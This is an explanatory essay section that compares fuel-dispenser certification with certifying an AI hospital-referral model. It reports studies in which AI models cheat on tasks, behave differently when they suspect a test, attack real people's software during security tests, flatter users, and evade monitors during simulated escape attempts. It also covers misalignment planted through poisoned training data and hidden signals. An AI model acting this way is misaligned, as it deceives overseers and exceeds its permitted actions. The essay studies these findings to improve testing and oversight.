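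Removing such a pattern is harder than detecting it. When Nadaf blocked a similar pattern throughout training, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow task. Editing the weights after training did not work. *Activation Steering* adjusted the misaligned Llama model's internal signals while it ran, which reduced its misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. Developers could not yet use these methods to divide a model into a controlled part and a part they may change freely.

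### Small changes between test points

Because a mechanical meter's error changes gradually with flow rate, an examiner can calculate the largest possible error between two test points. Suppose the error can change by at most 0.01 percentage points for each additional litre per minute. If tests at 20 and 30 litres per minute both show an error of +0.10%, the error between them cannot exceed 0.10% + 5 × 0.01% = 0.15%. Engineers can justify the limit on how fast the error changes because they know how friction and leakage vary with flow.

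Nobody has a comparable limit for text. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes, 20% of the data, contained a poisonous ingredient. They then asked the model ordinary questions, with and without a reference to the sea. When the user was bored on a road trip, the model never gave a misaligned answer, but when the user was bored on a fishing trip, it gave one 8.7% of the time. Asking how to make money quickly was also safe, but adding "in the maritime industry" led to misaligned answers in 4.3% of cases.

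In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the share rose to 22.3% when it was told to format its answers as program code. Further training on 10,000 harmless examples did not fully remove the problem, although the model could then pass the standard tests.

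Developers also can't safely infer one version's behaviour from that of neighbouring versions. On some questions, models trained with an intermediate share of insecure code gave more misaligned answers than models trained with less or more of it, so a developer that tested only the two extremes would have missed the worst version.

The researchers designed these models' training data to produce such results, so the percentages don't indicate how often ordinary retraining goes wrong. They do show that a clean result on one question can be a poor predictor of the result on a nearly identical one.

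For the referral model, the certifier can test a random sample of letters instead of inferring the model's errors between test points. If the test letters are drawn at random from those hospitals receive, the miss rate in the test is a fair estimate of the miss rate in use, however irregular the model's errors are. This holds only as long as the letters stay similar, so a new kind of clinic or a new letter template would require another test.

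Random sampling can still miss a fault that affects a small group. Suppose one urgent letter in 10,000 mentions a rare disease, and the model misses 8.7% of those letters. A test with 3,000 urgent letters would have less than a 3% chance of revealing one such miss. The overall claim could still be true, but these errors would all affect patients with the same disease. The certifier can look for such faults by changing one irrelevant detail in a letter, such as the patient's occupation or the layout, and checking that the score hardly changes. It should also know what the training data contained, because that suggests which details to vary.

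### Models that recognise a test

A fuel dispenser that has not been rigged runs the same calculation for an inspector as for a motorist. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests because engineers had written software to detect the tests. But a language model can recognise a test without anyone having programmed it to.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examines advanced models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that in 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation.

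This result shows that the certifier cannot assume the model treats a test like any other task. It does not show that the model behaved differently in 96% of runs, or how well the model can tell a test from real work. Measuring that ability would also require knowing how often the model raises the question in ordinary use. If it did so in 90% of ordinary tasks, its suspicion would be almost no evidence that it was being tested.

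Studies of whether models behave differently when they recognise a test have had mixed results. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an experiment in which only five of 25 models changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1% when they appeared to be under observation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports another team's finding that models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested.

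*SayDo* (2026) reports less reassuring results from language models controlling simulated robots. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, since the tasks that looked most artificial may also have been the easiest to refuse, and the study found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes.

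A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, comes closer to showing cause and effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one task for this comparison, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Still, they suggest that an old test could stop being reliable when a developer releases a better model.

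A model can also behave worse when it recognises that it is in a simulation, because its actions there seem to have no consequences (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026). In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during one of AISI's security tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed it was in a simulation.

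A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one, because a model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and that Anthropic and AISI disagreed over whether better training or recognition of the test explained the improvement. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

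The referral model is fairly easy to protect against this problem. The certifier can feed test letters into the ordinary queue, where they look like all the others, or choose letters from the log after the model has scored them. Inspectors who buy fuel in an unmarked car use the same idea.

It works much less well for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. A certifier cannot wait for an agent to attack a real hospital, so it has to stage the situation, and the agent may notice. The alternative is to monitor agents in use, but AISI found that this is becoming harder too. In its most weakly protected simulation, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempted escapes succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. The monitor had access only to the model's actions, not its reasoning, and the developer's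 safeguards were off.

### Who examines a model, and who pays

A type of fuel dispenser may stay on sale for years, under technical requirements that rarely change. By contrast, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 by early September 2026 and released Mythos 5.2 in November. A three-month approval process for Mythos 5.1 would have ended after Mythos 5.2 was out.

Independent examination of such models is also voluntary. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released that version without first giving it to AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) adds that this was the first time AISI had been left out of the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, but Anthropic decided whether to allow this. A dispenser manufacturer, by contrast,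 cannot legally sell its product without going through the notified body.

Frequent releases also make testing expensive. If three specialists each spend two minutes on each of the 30,000 letters in the referral test, they need a combined 3,000 hours per release. With four releases a year and an assumed €80 an hour, testing would cost €960,000 a year, or €9,600 for each hospital in a group of 100. By comparison, the €50,000 examination assumed earlier for a software update comes to €5 for each of 10,000 dispensers, and the manufacturer may not need another one for years.

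Dispenser manufacturers pay for their own examinations, which gives a notified body some reason to be lenient so that it keeps their business. AI developers who need a new certificate every quarter would be even more valuable customers. Taxpayers fund AISI, which avoids this conflict but makes the public pay for testing private products. The hospitals could instead pay a small fee per letter into a common fund, which would assign the certifier so that developers couldn't choose the most lenient one.

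### Certifying the developer's process

A certifier could reduce these costs by approving a developer's process instead of each version. It would examine how the developer selects letters, who labels them, which tests a release must pass and how complaints are handled. The developer could then release new versions without further approval until the next audit, much as a car manufacturer with an approved update process decides for itself whether a change needs new approval.

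This has advantages besides speed. An auditor can discover that tired junior staff label the letters late at night, which would affect every future version but might not show up in a test of one. A model also can't detect an audit of its developer's records. And training data strongly affects how a model behaves in unusual situations, so it makes sense to check the data before training starts.

The objection is that a good training process does not reliably produce a good model. In *Activation Oracles*, the same training procedure, applied to different models and data, produced one model that was clearly misaligned and five that were not. Domingues and colleagues also used one procedure, and their results ranged from almost no change to severe misalignment. If a factory's dispensers varied this much, it would have to test every one.

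Inspecting a model's training data may not be enough to prevent a bad result. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained a model to be misaligned and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model could become misaligned too, even though an auditor reading its training data would have seen only harmless numbers. This matters in practice because many developers now train on text written by other models.

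The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users passed OpenAI's release process, which had no test for flattery. An auditor might well have approved that process a month earlier.

European metrology requires both approaches. A dispenser manufacturer with an audited quality system still needs a notified body to examine the design. For the referral model, the certifier could audit the developer once a year and still test every release on fresh letters. A developer with a good record might be allowed to release a new version and have it tested in the following weeks, provided that the hospitals can return to the old version within hours. If the new version failed, the hospitals would also have to re-sort every letter it had handled, because returning to the old version does not move a patient out of the wrong queue.
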